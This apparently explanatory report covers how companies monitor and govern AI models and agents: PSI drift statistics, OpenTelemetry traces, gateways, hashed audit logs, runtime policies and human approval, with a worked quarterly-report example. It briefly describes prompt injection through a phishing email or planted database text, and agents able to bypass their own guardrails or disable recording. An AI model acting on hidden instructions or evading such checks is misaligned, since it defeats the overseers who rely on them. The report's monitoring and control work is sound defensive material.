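# Monitoring AI Models and Agents Inside Companies: Governance Tools, Orchestration and Aggregation

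## What it means to monitor AI inside a company

AI monitoring means measuring AI systems after an organisation has put them to use. The measurements range from response times and running costs to checks on whether a forecast came true, an answer revealed private data, or a program sent an unauthorised email. The practice grew out of software engineering. By 2008 developers were building automated checks into the whole cycle of writing and releasing code, and machine-learning specialists later did the same for predictive models. Language models have made monitoring harder, especially since companies began letting them act through other software, because a company must then track a sequence of events as well as judge an output.

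The broadest official definition of monitoring comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines it as any measurement, continuous or occasional, of a system that is at least partly in operation. The paper sorts these measurements into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. The paper draws on three workshops held in 2025 and 87 publications, so it is a good record of what practitioners find difficult, but it has no figures on how often monitoring fails.

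Companies need to monitor AI systems after release because pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, real use is more varied, and the same input can produce different outputs on different days. There is little agreement beyond that. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as nascent.

### Models, applications and agents

A predictive model takes a set of inputs and returns a number or a label, such as the probability that a borrower will default. A person or another program then acts on the result. The model's typical fault is drift, a change over time in the inputs, outputs or accuracy of a model in use. If borrowers change and the model doesn't, its scores can become less accurate without looking any different. A lender may also need years to learn which loans went bad, and Rao and colleagues report that correct answers to check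 a model against are often delayed, costly or missing. Where the score decides something about a person, the company also needs to be able to give reasons and correct mistakes, as the research firm Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) points out in a review of governance products.

A language-model application uses a language model within a fixed procedure. For example, a customer-service assistant might look up passages in the company's manuals and write an answer from them. The output is free text, so there is seldom one right answer to compare it with. The application can produce a fluent statement that the manuals do not support, or repeat confidential information from them. The provider can also substitute a new model without any action by the company that runs the application, and this may change its quality, cost and contractual exposure.

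An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database query or a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, acknowledges that there is no consensus on the definition of an agent. *Building effective agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes workflows, which follow steps that a programmer wrote in advance, from agents, in which the language model directs the process. Most company systems mix the two, according to IMDA.

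The distinction between fixed procedures and agents matters for monitoring because a company can specify in advance what a fixed procedure should do and check each run against that. It can set limits for an agent in advance, but the agent generates its sequence of steps as it runs.

Agents have the weaknesses of the language models they use, with larger consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with partner cyber agencies, gives the example of an agent that monitors an inbox and downloads malware after an attacker hides instructions in a phishing email. The same attack on a chatbot would produce only bad text. An agent can also make a small mistake early on and base every later step on it, a risk Anthropic calls compounding errors.

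The damage that follows depends on two properties that IMDA distinguishes. The action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions allow, and autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to proceed. A highly autonomous agent with read-only access can waste money and mislead the people who read its output, while an agent that follows a strict procedure may destroy records in a single step if it can write to the database.

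### Dividing the work and combining the answers

Suppose a company automates its quarterly report. When a finance manager requests the report, an orchestrator, the component that assigns the parts of a task and collects the results, passes the work to two agents. The data agent reads the customer and finance databases and returns figures. The writing agent drafts the report from those figures and emails it to a list of recipients. The data agent has no access to email and the writing agent has no access to the databases, so neither agent's permissions show that the workflow as a whole can both read customer records and send messages.

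Orchestration means dividing a task among several agents or models and directing their work. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), written at the software vendor Skan AI, gives an example from lending. Its orchestration layer splits a loan application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, runs some of these in parallel, and checks the combined results against a required format before passing them on. The paper proposes a design but does not measure how well such checks work. When a language model divides the task, as in the version Anthropic describes, the subtasks depend on the request, so nobody can know which agent did what without a record of that run.

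Aggregation means producing one result from several AI systems by voting, selecting, merging or routing. Suppose three models check whether the draft report reveals a customer's name, and one raises a flag while the other two find nothing. The draft goes out under majority vote, but not under a rule that any flag stops the process. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) advises developers to choose the rule before they build, whether that is majority vote, averaged confidence or deference to the most specialised agent. For monitoring, a company should keep each model's vote, because the final result alone doesn't show that one model objected.

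Routing belongs here too, though only one model answers. A router might send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. If it mistakes a hard question for an easy one, the poor answer will look like the cheap model's failure unless the record also includes the router's choice. Many systems do both kinds of work, since an orchestrator that collects results usually has to merge them.

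### Four activities under one label

Four activities are worth distinguishing, though vendors and the trade press tend to treat observing, monitoring and governing AI as a single product category. *The 10 Coolest AI Observability And Governance Tools Of 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026), published by the trade outlet CRN, is one example.

Monitoring, in a narrower sense than NIST's, means watching signals and raising an alarm when one looks wrong. Someone has to choose the signals in advance. For the quarterly report, they might be the cost of a run, the number of database queries and the number of recipients.

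Observability is the ability to reconstruct what happened, even in cases nobody foresaw. OpenTelemetry is a project that provides common tools for recording software behaviour. Its *Observability primer* says that developers have recorded enough when they can investigate a problem without adding more recording. Timestamped messages alone are usually not enough because they lack context, such as where a call came from. A trace, the ordered record of one run, provides that context. For example, if an alarm shows that the report went to an outside address, an engineer can use a good trace to find out that the address came from a customer record, which the data agent had returned along with the figures.

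Evaluation means judging quality. OpenTelemetry gives an example from ordinary software, where a web shop can be up 100% of the time and still be unreliable if clicking on black shoes does not always put black shoes in the cart. Evaluating the quarterly report likewise means checking whether the revenue figure is right and whether the text follows from the data. People, fixed tests or another language model with a marking scheme can do the judging.

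*Adoption Telemetry* (2026) observes that commercial platforms now collect traces, costs, delays and quality grades together, but that intended users may still abandon an agent that passes every benchmark. The platform then shows that usage is falling but not why.

Governance is deciding who may do what and who answers for the result. According to *AGL-1* (2026), the focus of governance shifts from reviewing outputs to controlling actions when companies use agents, and the necessary controls include permitted tools, approval points, spending limits and rollback procedures. The term is broader in the market, where Frontier finds at least four jobs sold as "AI governance": running the company's AI programme, assuring the behaviour of particular systems, authorising decisions in production, and detecting attacks. Other labels are also used broadly. For example, Microsoft's *Your AI steering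 committee’s 2026 checklist* includes an inventory of AI assets and oversight dashboards under "observability".

The confusion matters in practice because a buyer may assume that a tool that shows an agent's activity in detail can also control it. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) notes that observability tools collect data for later inspection and do not change what an agent does during a run. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) argues further that monitoring fails as a form of governance, because a monitor detects some violations after they happen, and once it has the authority to block actions it is no longer a monitor. Both papers favour controls that act during execution, so the contrast supports their own case.

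The distinction is sound, but the conclusion that monitoring fails seems too strong, because late detection is still useful when a fault would otherwise recur. For example, if this quarter's report used the wrong exchange rate, discovering the error afterwards can keep it out of the next one.

*The Two Boundaries* also argues that a 1% gap for a single action adds up, because agents perform hundreds or thousands of actions per task. If each action had an independent 1% chance of escaping the monitor, a run of 100 actions would contain at least one unseen action with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Most unseen actions would be harmless, and independence is a poor assumption because a monitor with no connection to a particular tool will miss every use of it and may miss nothing else. The figure is useful mainly as a warning that good coverage of single actions can still mean poor coverage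 of whole runs.

### What a company has to be able to answer

Behind all four activities stand four questions: what is running, what did it do, was that acceptable, and who can stop it?

**What is running?** Companies usually track this with a registry, an inventory of their models, agents and tools that lists owners and permissions. A registry is difficult to keep by hand. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), a paper from the vendor Aurite AI, points out that anyone who can call a programming interface can create an agent, and that an agent may exist for a single task.

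*AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes building the inventory from monitoring records and describes the result as more complete and more current than any hand-kept list. This can be true only for systems that send records. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about systems that don't, such as AI services that employees use through personal accounts.

Oswal and Cadeddu propose comparing several sources and looking for disagreements between them. A running program with a credential that appears in no known code deserves attention first. They have written the scanning software, but say that their product does not yet run it. An inventory also needs to record versions, because changing a tool's description can alter an agent's behaviour without any change to the code.

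A trace shows what an agent did only if the company can tell the actors apart. An agent identity is a credential that belongs to one agent and distinguishes its actions from those of people and other agents. If the data agent logs in with the finance manager's password, the database log will record the manager as the one reading customer records. Scattered records are another obstacle, since the orchestrator, the databases and the mail server may each keep their own. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging among the main operational barriers.

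Recording systems also break, sometimes without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that a component meant to verify their records checked nothing for fifty days while its status showed as ready. The component was considered healthy as long as it produced no errors, and it produced none because it was disconnected.

An AI system's work has to meet more than one standard to be acceptable. For example, the revenue figure in a quarterly report may be correct, but the email that contains it may breach a confidentiality rule. *AI Application Operations* (2026) similarly argues that a predictive model can become more accurate but less fair, or stop complying with the law, so a company has to watch for departures from its intended norms as well as changes in the data. It also cites reviews which found that monitoring in industry is often limited to technical metrics.

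Some standards are simple enough to automate. A guardrail is an automated check on a single input, output or action, such as a search for account numbers in an outgoing email. But a company will probably need someone who knows the business to judge whether a report gives a fair picture of the quarter.

**Who can stop it?** One place to intervene is a gateway, a network point through which calls to models, tools or other agents pass and can be logged or blocked. A gateway that checks only destinations is of limited use here, because the writing agent is allowed to reach the mail server and the doubt is about whom it writes to and what it says. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the agent must ask permission for each action, giving its details, and a kill switch is checked on every request, so a halt takes effect at the next action. If the permission service fails, however, every agent that depends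 on it stops. Oswal and Cadeddu report no measured outcomes from their pilots.

The two agents may also need different kinds of human oversight. IMDA describes oversight ranging from a person who reviews every action to one who only observes and may audit afterwards. The data agent only reads, so reviewing its work afterwards might be enough. The writing agent's email cannot be recalled, so a person has to approve it before it is sent.

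Someone must also have the authority to act, and companies have not settled who. One open question at the NIST workshops was "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Microsoft's four questions for steering committees cover which agents exist, who uses them, what they can reach and what they produce, but not who can halt them. In the quarterly-report workflow, the company has to decide who can stop each agent separately, since stopping the orchestrator may not stop a writing agent that already has its draft and its list of recipients.

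## How models and agents are recorded: drift statistics and traces

To answer questions about its AI systems, a company needs different records for predictive models than for agents. A predictive model makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, so a company can compare this month's cases with earlier ones. An agent may take different steps each time, so the company needs a record of every run.

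### Input drift, output drift and accuracy

A lender's model might estimate the chance that an applicant will default within a year. Input drift is a change in the data the model receives, such as applicants' incomes, and output drift is a change in the scores it produces. Accuracy loss means the scores no longer match what borrowers go on to do.

The lender can measure both kinds of drift every day because it already has the data, and comparing them can help locate a fault. If incomes drift but scores don't, the model may give income little weight. If scores drift while each input looks the same as before, someone may have changed the model, or the inputs may be arriving in new combinations. For example, checks on one variable at a time will miss a large rise in young applicants who want large loans if the total numbers of young applicants and large loans stay the same.

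Accuracy takes much longer to measure. A loan made in January cannot count as a success until the following January. Early figures are also misleading, because a default can happen within months but a success takes a full year to confirm, so the first outcomes to arrive are all bad. The lender also never learns how rejected applicants would have behaved, so it cannot tell when it has turned away good customers. An early signal such as a missed payment helps, but many people who miss a payment never default. Until outcomes arrive, the lender has to rely mostly on drift.

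### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure drift with the population stability index (PSI), according to Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*. The calculation starts by dividing a variable into ranges, called bins, and finding the share of cases in each bin at two times. The expected share usually comes from the data that the developers used to build the model, and the actual share comes from current data. Fiddler AI's *Measuring Data Drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, describes how to combine them:

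PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Suppose the lender sorts its scores into low, medium and high risk. When it built the model, 50% of applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high. This month the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

| Risk band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
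| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |

The products add up to about 0.14. No product can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. The index is therefore zero only when the two sets of shares match exactly. It has no upper limit, and an empty bin makes it infinite unless the analyst merges that bin with another or adds a small correction.

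Yurdakul and Naranjo cite the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher means significant change. The lender's 0.14 is moderate by this rule. Other guides, including Fiddler AI's and *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* from the statistical software maker Minitab, put the upper threshold at 0.2. A value of 0.22 could therefore count as moderate at one company and significant at another.

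The thresholds have a weak basis. Yurdakul and Naranjo note that few studies have examined the index's statistical properties. Fixed cut-offs are also a problem because the expected size of the index depends on the number of bins and the number of new cases. For small changes, ln(actual ÷ expected) is close to the difference between the actual and expected shares divided by the expected share. The index multiplied by the number of new cases then behaves like the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of whether counts differ by more than chance. If nothing has really changed and the original sample was large, that statistic averages one less than the number of bins.

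With ten bins and 100 applicants this month, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, and a value above 0.17 about one time in twenty. The lender would often investigate what looked like a moderate change but was only noise. With 10,000 applicants, this average falls to about 0.0009. A value of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a real change, but under the rule of thumb it would count as little change.

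Tom (2022), in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*, points out that the number of bins and their boundaries can also affect the result. If the lender above merged its medium and high bands, the shares would go from 50/50 to 35/65 and the index would fall from 0.14 to 0.09, which is below the first threshold. Tom also objects that the common version of the index ignores the order of the bins. With three equal bins, moving a tenth of all applicants from low to medium risk gives the same value as moving them from low to high.

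Even well-measured drift does not show whether a model's predictions have become less accurate. Suppose that 2% of low-risk borrowers default, 5% of medium-risk and 10% of high-risk, exactly as the model predicts. The shift in the example would raise the overall default rate from 4.5% to 5.7%. The lender would want to know this, but the model's predictions for each band would still be correct. If the shares instead stayed at 50/30/20 while a recession doubled the default rate in each band, the index would be zero even though the model underestimated losses by half.

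Minitab advises users to investigate how drift affects a model's performance and to consider changing the thresholds accordingly. This is sensible, but it requires data on outcomes, which arrives late. Drift statistics are probably most useful for catching sudden faults in the data, such as a supplier starting to send monthly incomes instead of annual ones, because users can detect these faults without waiting a year for outcomes.

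Companies can apply the same index to language-model applications if they can find suitable bins, such as question topic or answer length. The index is much less useful for agents, because a stable mix of requests and answers reveals little about what the agent did between them.

### The trace of one run

A trace divides a run into timed steps called spans. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes the usual arrangement as a tree, with the agent's span at the top and its model calls and tool calls below. Each span has the trace's identifier, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, which is the span that started it.

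The following table is a possible trace of the quarterly-report workflow. In this run, the report goes to an address outside the company.

| Span | Parent | Step | What the span should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The orchestrator starts | The request, the finance manager's identity, the orchestrator's version |
| 2 | 1 | Model call to divide the task | Model requested, model that answered, tokens, instructions for each agent |
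| 3 | 1 | Handoff to the data agent | The agent's name, identifier and version, and its task |
| 4 | 3 | Model call to choose the queries | Model, tokens, the queries it proposed |
| 5 | 3 | Tool call to the finance database | The query, the credential, the revenue figures |
| 6 | 3 | Tool call to the customer database | The query, the credential, the records, including a contact address |
| 7 | 1 | Handoff to the writing agent | The agent's name, identifier and version, and everything it received |
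| 8 | 7 | Model call to draft the report | Model, tokens, the draft, the proposed recipients |
| 9 | 7 | Human approval | The approver's identity and what the screen displayed |
| 10 | 7 | Tool call to send the email | Recipients, attachment, credential, the mail server's reply |

An engineer tracing the outside address would start at span 10 and work backwards. The address appears among the proposed recipients in span 8, in the writing agent's input in span 7, and in the customer record in span 6, but not in the original request. Span 9 might show why nobody stopped the email. For example, the approver may have seen the draft but not the list of recipients.

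The engineer could not have traced the address from the parent links alone. They record which step started which, and span 7's parent is the orchestrator in span 1, not the database query in span 6. The engineer also needs the contents of the handoff and the tool calls. A handoff is easy to record incompletely, because developers may log that the writing agent started but not what it received.

If the company had kept only the output, it would have the report and the address it went to. The same output could result from a manager who typed the wrong address, a data agent that returned too much, a writing agent that misread its instructions, or an attacker who planted text in the database, and each fault needs a different repair. Some problems leave no sign in the output. For example, a data agent that reads 40,000 customer records to calculate a single total produces the same report as one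 that queries the database for the total. A fuller trace makes it possible to find such faults, though only experiments can measure how much it helps a reviewer in practice.

Traces should record versions in separate fields. In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span can include the agent's version, the model the application requested (for example, gpt-4) and the model that generated the response (for example, gpt-4-0613). A company that logs both model names can notice when a provider starts serving a different version under the same general name, as long as the provider reports the specific version.

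Identity is harder to record because the email in span 10 involves the writing agent, the credential it presented to the mail server, and the finance manager who asked for the report. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, the documentation for a commercial platform, describes a unique identity for each agent, which the agent can use to act as itself or on behalf of a user. The record should show which it did, because the manager's permissions may be much wider than the agent's.

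OpenTelemetry's agent identifier does not settle this, because it is a label that software writes into a span, not a credential that another system has checked. The agent conventions, as they stood before a move in June 2026, also list no field for the person an agent acts for. Unless it adds such a field, a company that follows the conventions could therefore know which agent sent the email but not who asked for it.

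### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions give standard names to operations such as calling a model (`chat`), starting an agent (`invoke_agent`) and running a tool (`execute_tool`), and to the fields that belong with each. OpenTelemetry already had a common way to transport records between systems, but Wang (2026) observes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data and still disagree about what a call to a language model means. The conventions also include a standard place for a quality score, although another program or a person has to do the scoring.

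OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* says the project is standardising records mainly to keep customers from depending on one supplier's format. A company whose agents produce records that only one product can read has to rewrite its recording code to switch products.

In the talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring vendor Datadog, recounts that several outside projects invented their own names in 2023 and early 2024, before OpenTelemetry had formed a working group. The early official versions were sparse and had nothing for tools or agents. Version 1.37, in mid-2025, added a proper structure for messages, and versions 1.38 to 1.41 filled many of the gaps.

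Wang reports that in June 2026 the project moved the conventions into a separate repository so that they could change independently of the rest of OpenTelemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, confirms that nobody maintains that copy any more. On 21 August the new repository still had no official release. According to Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026), everything in it still had the status "Development" as of 4 December 2026, so names can change.

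At least one field name seems to have changed already. Many providers charge less for input that they have stored from an earlier call, and the older copy of the conventions records input written to that store as `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`. Holloran gives the name as `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`. A cost report built on one name will miss data recorded under the other. Groves warns that such mismatches produce zeros on a dashboard with no error message, so a manager may conclude that nothing happened when the software read the wrong field.

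Compatibility claims therefore need testing. Groves ranks products by how closely they follow the conventions. He finds that some convert the standard names into their own, some send numbers as text, and one attaches tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. In the quarterly-report trace, span 10 would then not appear as a separate step. Groves calls the ranking personal, and Datadog competes with some of the products in it, but customers can check the claims by inspecting the raw records. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's own Python package still used an older format unless the developer switched on the new one.

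Correctly named fields can still hold numbers that aren't comparable. The conventions define input tokens as the total, including tokens read from the provider's cache. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count includes cached tokens but Anthropic's leaves them out. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them cached, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. A company that copied both figures into the same column would think the Anthropic call was a tenth the size of the OpenAI call, even though they were the same size.

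How much work it takes to set up recording depends on the software. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, shows that a developer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models from Python with one line of code. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), a new agent framework takes substantial engineering time, because engineers have to find where to attach the recording code, match the framework's operations to the conventions and test the result. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing their work.

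Duggan (2026) complains in *OTel Isn't Going Well (And I Made A Spreadsheet About It)* that OpenTelemetry as a whole seems perpetually unfinished and that vendors' own recording kits are far easier to install. But he credits the project with staying neutral between vendors, even though vendors employ most of its maintainers. It seems reasonable for a company choosing now to adopt the conventions, note which version each system uses, and expect to rename some fields later.

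### Where to take the record

Code that records activity from inside the agent can capture the most, including model calls, handoffs, local calculations and the exact arguments for each tool. But someone has to add that code. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* notes that applications often run tools directly, and encourages developers to manually record any tool calls that automatic software does not cover. If a developer forgets, the records look the same as if the tool had never been used. An agent with enough access to the computer it runs on might also be able to alter or disable the recording. Even a complete set of spans does not expose the model's private reasoning, as Wang notes.

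A gateway does not depend on each team of developers in this way, because calls to models and tools pass through it. It can record which model answered, how long it took, how many tokens it used and whether the call failed. According to Wang, it misses planning, document searches and tool work inside the application, as well as any call that goes around it. If the data agent calculates a growth rate in its own memory and gets it wrong, the gateway has no record of the calculation. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway and software that records more of the agent's activity, so it has an interest in promoting gateways and in pointing out what they miss, but the limitation is real. Google Cloud likewise describes its gateway's records as coming from the network layer, where a step that never leaves the agent's own process would not appear.

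The systems an agent acts on usually keep logs too. A customer database can log the queries it ran, and a mail server can log the messages it accepted and delivered. These logs are the best evidence that an action took effect, because an agent's trace may show an attempt to send an email that the server then rejected. They also cover agents that nobody registered. However, the mail server's log doesn't show why the agent chose a recipient, which model it used or which run the message belonged to, and it can identify the agent only if the agent has its own credential.

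Comparing the records is useful because each has different gaps. If the mail server accepted twelve messages from the writing agent's account and the traces contain only eleven, one message was sent without being traced. The company can match individual entries only if they share an identifier, so the agent needs to pass the trace's identifier with each request. If a system along the way drops it, a single run will appear as two unrelated fragments. A company that can't afford all three records for every agent should probably start with the target systems' logs for actions it cannot reverse, and add detailed traces where it needs to explain those actions.

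### Cost, sampling and retention

Full traces are large partly because an agent normally sends the model the whole history of the run at every step. If a run has 20 model calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the run contains 40,000 tokens of distinct text. A trace that saves the full input for every call will hold 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 20), or 420,000 tokens. Storing each message once and referring to it from the spans avoids most of this duplication.

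Another way to save money is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. The simplest method is to decide at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. OpenTelemetry asks developers to supply details such as the operation and the requested model when a span begins, so that the sampling software can use them. But nobody knows at that point whether the run will go wrong. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 runs send data to the wrong place, a company that keeps a random 1% of traces has less than a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of keeping even one from a faulty run.

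The company can instead decide whether to keep a trace when the run ends, and keep every trace that contains an error, an unusual cost or an email to an outside address. It must then hold all the spans until the run finishes, and know in advance which signs matter. Random sampling works well for estimating the average response time of a customer-service assistant with millions of conversations, but there is little reason to sample a workflow that runs four times a year.

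Apart from any periods the law sets, how long to keep records depends on what they are for. An engineer may need traces for only a few weeks to fix a slow service. The lender needs each score, with its inputs and model version, until it learns whether the borrower defaulted. If it deletes these records after 90 days, it can't compare the scores with the outcomes it learns a year later.

### Personal data and tampering

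A detailed trace can contain customers' names, confidential figures and anything that users typed into a prompt, so OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out instructions, inputs and outputs by default. They also make the arguments and results of tool calls optional. By default, the quarterly-report trace would show that the writing agent used its email tool, but not the recipients, so the company could not trace the outside address.

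OpenTelemetry describes two alternatives to the default. Developers can put the content directly on the spans, which it considers best where the volume is manageable and the storage meets any privacy rules, for example in testing. Or they can store the content elsewhere, with separate access controls, and put only a reference on the span, which it recommends for production systems with sensitive data or large amounts of data. The upload software should run even if the sampling software drops the span, so a company can in principle sample its performance data and still have the full text of every run.

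A trace store needs separate access controls because it can expose data that the company restricted to certain agents. The company in the example gave only the data agent access to customer records. If the full trace contains those records, every engineer who can read traces can read them too. Holloran suspects that a tracing vendor often has looser access controls than the company's own database. The company can reduce the risk by recording the number of records and their identifiers instead of their contents, or only the part of an email address after the @ sign. That part of the address would still have shown that the report left the company.

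Records that may serve as evidence also need protection against alteration. A common method uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from a piece of data and changes if the data changes. If each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, changing an old entry invalidates every later hash. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Algen.AI, propose in *TRACCIA* a governance platform that builds a hashed ledger of this general kind from OpenTelemetry traces. They present the platform as a source of evidence for compliance with the EU's AI Act.

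Hashes can reveal later changes but cannot show that the original entry was true or that the log is complete, because a span the agent never sent leaves no broken link. Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to a separate team or an outside party. It also helps to send entries immediately to a store where the agent can add records but not change them.

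Tamper resistance can conflict with privacy, because a company may have to delete personal data from a log designed to prevent deletion. One solution is to chain only the hashes and store the content separately, so that deleting the content doesn't break the chain. But someone can easily recover an email address from its hash by hashing likely addresses and looking for a match. Adding a long random value to the address before hashing prevents this, as long as the company keeps that value secret and deletes it along with the content.

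## Rules that depend on what an agent has already done

A good trace lets an engineer find out afterwards how an outside address got onto the recipient list of a quarterly report. To stop the email before it is sent, the company has to apply a rule while the agents are still working. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that such a rule has to take the whole run so far into account. Reading a customer database and sending an email are both normal, but an email sent after the database was read may be a data leak, which checking either step alone would not reveal.

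*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, gives a simple example. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then copies a confidential inventory over the report file and runs the same upload command again. The company should allow the first upload and block the second, although the commands are identical.

Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's reference implementation, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Later papers by other groups tested systems of this kind, and their results are relevant to several parts of the argument.

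### The policy function

In this framework a run is a path, a sequence of steps that each have a type, an input and an output. A step is a call to a language model, a call to a tool, or a delegation to another agent. Before each new step, software evaluates a set of policies, each of which is a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
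- P is the path so far.
- s* is the action the agent proposes. Its input is known but its output isn't, because the action hasn't happened yet.
- Σ is information that the company keeps across all its agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that carrying out s* would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision later. In practice, most policies return only 0 or 1 and need only a few facts about the path, such as the highest sensitivity of the data read so far, whether anyone has given approval, and the number of steps. Software can update these facts after each step without rereading the whole path.

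Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Depending on the score, the software lets the action pass, steers the run (for example, by asking a person), or blocks the action and ends the task.

The paper describes v as the probability that the action violates at least one policy, but this is true only if violations of different policies are independent. If two policies each return 0.3 because of the same doubt about whether an address belongs to the company, the formula gives 0.51, while the real probability is still 0.3. Ten policies that each return only 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, and the paper acknowledges that a large set of policies could block actions that no single policy would.

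### What simpler controls can enforce

The paper examines five of the other controls that companies already use. One is an instruction in the agent's prompt, such as never to email customer data without approval. This makes a violation less likely but can't rule one out, because the model may misread the instruction or follow a contrary one hidden in a document.

Access permissions do prevent actions. As a policy function, a permission returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 otherwise. The result doesn't depend on the path, the content of the action or the shared information, so an agent that may read the database and may send email can do both in any order. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes the same limit in Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, which is stateless by design. Some vendors now claim that their products go further.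 *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) cites one example, the "temporal policies" in Amazon's agent platform.

Guardrails in the agent's own code could in principle check earlier steps too, but because they are there, an agent that can write code may be able to get around them. Oswal and Cadeddu add that the team that builds the agent also changes its guardrails, in the same release and under the same pressure.

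A content filter outside the agent can find an account number in an email regardless of what the agent did earlier, but it can't detect that a bland paragraph about a company draws on confidential deal documents. Human approval is the most flexible of the five because a person who sees the whole path can use judgement that can't be reduced to a formula, but it also has limits.

Kaptein and colleagues conclude that companies can enforce a rule about an agent's earlier steps only at runtime. This seems too strong, because a company can also enforce such a rule in advance by prohibiting one of the steps. For example, it could ban outside email from every workflow that reads customer data. The ban would prevent those workflows from leaking data by email, but it would also block a legitimate email to the auditors. The better argument for path-dependent rules is that they can give the same protection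 while blocking fewer legitimate actions, which experiments can test.

### The limits of human approval

A reviewer judges one action at one moment. If the data agent has already read records it had no reason to read, rejecting the email doesn't undo that. An attacker can also lead an agent through a series of harmless-looking steps so that the final request for approval looks reasonable.

The volume of requests also limits human approval. If a company has 2,000 runs a day and each needs one three-minute approval, the reviews take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 13 people. A rule that sends only the riskiest 5% of runs to a person reduces this to five hours, but the company then depends on the rule to choose the right 5%. For this reason, Kaptein and colleagues treat approval as a step that a policy should require, not as a replacement for policies.

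Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, try to derive a limit from the law of requisite variety, a principle that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby developed in the 1950s. It holds that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. They write the condition for human oversight as:

human variety × G ≥ agent variety

G is the gain from tools that sort, summarise and route requests. The condition must hold at the busiest time, not just on average. In the example above, sending only 5% of runs to a person gives a gain of 20, if the number of requests is a reasonable proxy for variety.

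Telukunta and colleagues are right about capacity, but their claim that unaided oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially" goes too far. A reviewer doesn't need a different response to every fault, because the same refusal stops a data leak or a wrong payment. The reviewer does need enough time and information to recognise the fault. The paper also states the law in terms of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, as H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O), where A is the agents' behaviour and O the reviewers' responses. The right-hand side is the information that behaviour and responses share, which can never exceed H(O). The condition therefore holds for any reviewer, even one who approves requests by tossing a coin, so it can't show whether oversight is adequate.

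A request can also become invalid while a person is reviewing it. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits. One agent asks for approval to spend the last credit, and before the reviewer answers, another agent spends it. The request was within the limit when the agent made it, but acting on the approval would now exceed the limit. The company has to either reserve the credit while the request is pending or check the limit again after the reviewer approves it, before the agent spends the credit.

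### The report that went outside

Suppose the company rates its data from 0 (public) to 4 (most sensitive), with unpublished revenue at 2 and customer records at 3. It applies two of the example policies from Kaptein and colleagues. The first returns 1 for any external action by a high-risk agent unless the path contains a human approval. The second applies to any action that sends data outside, and returns the highest sensitivity so far divided by 4, the top of the scale.

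| Proposed step | Highest sensitivity so far | Approval in path | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the finance database | 0 | no | 0 |
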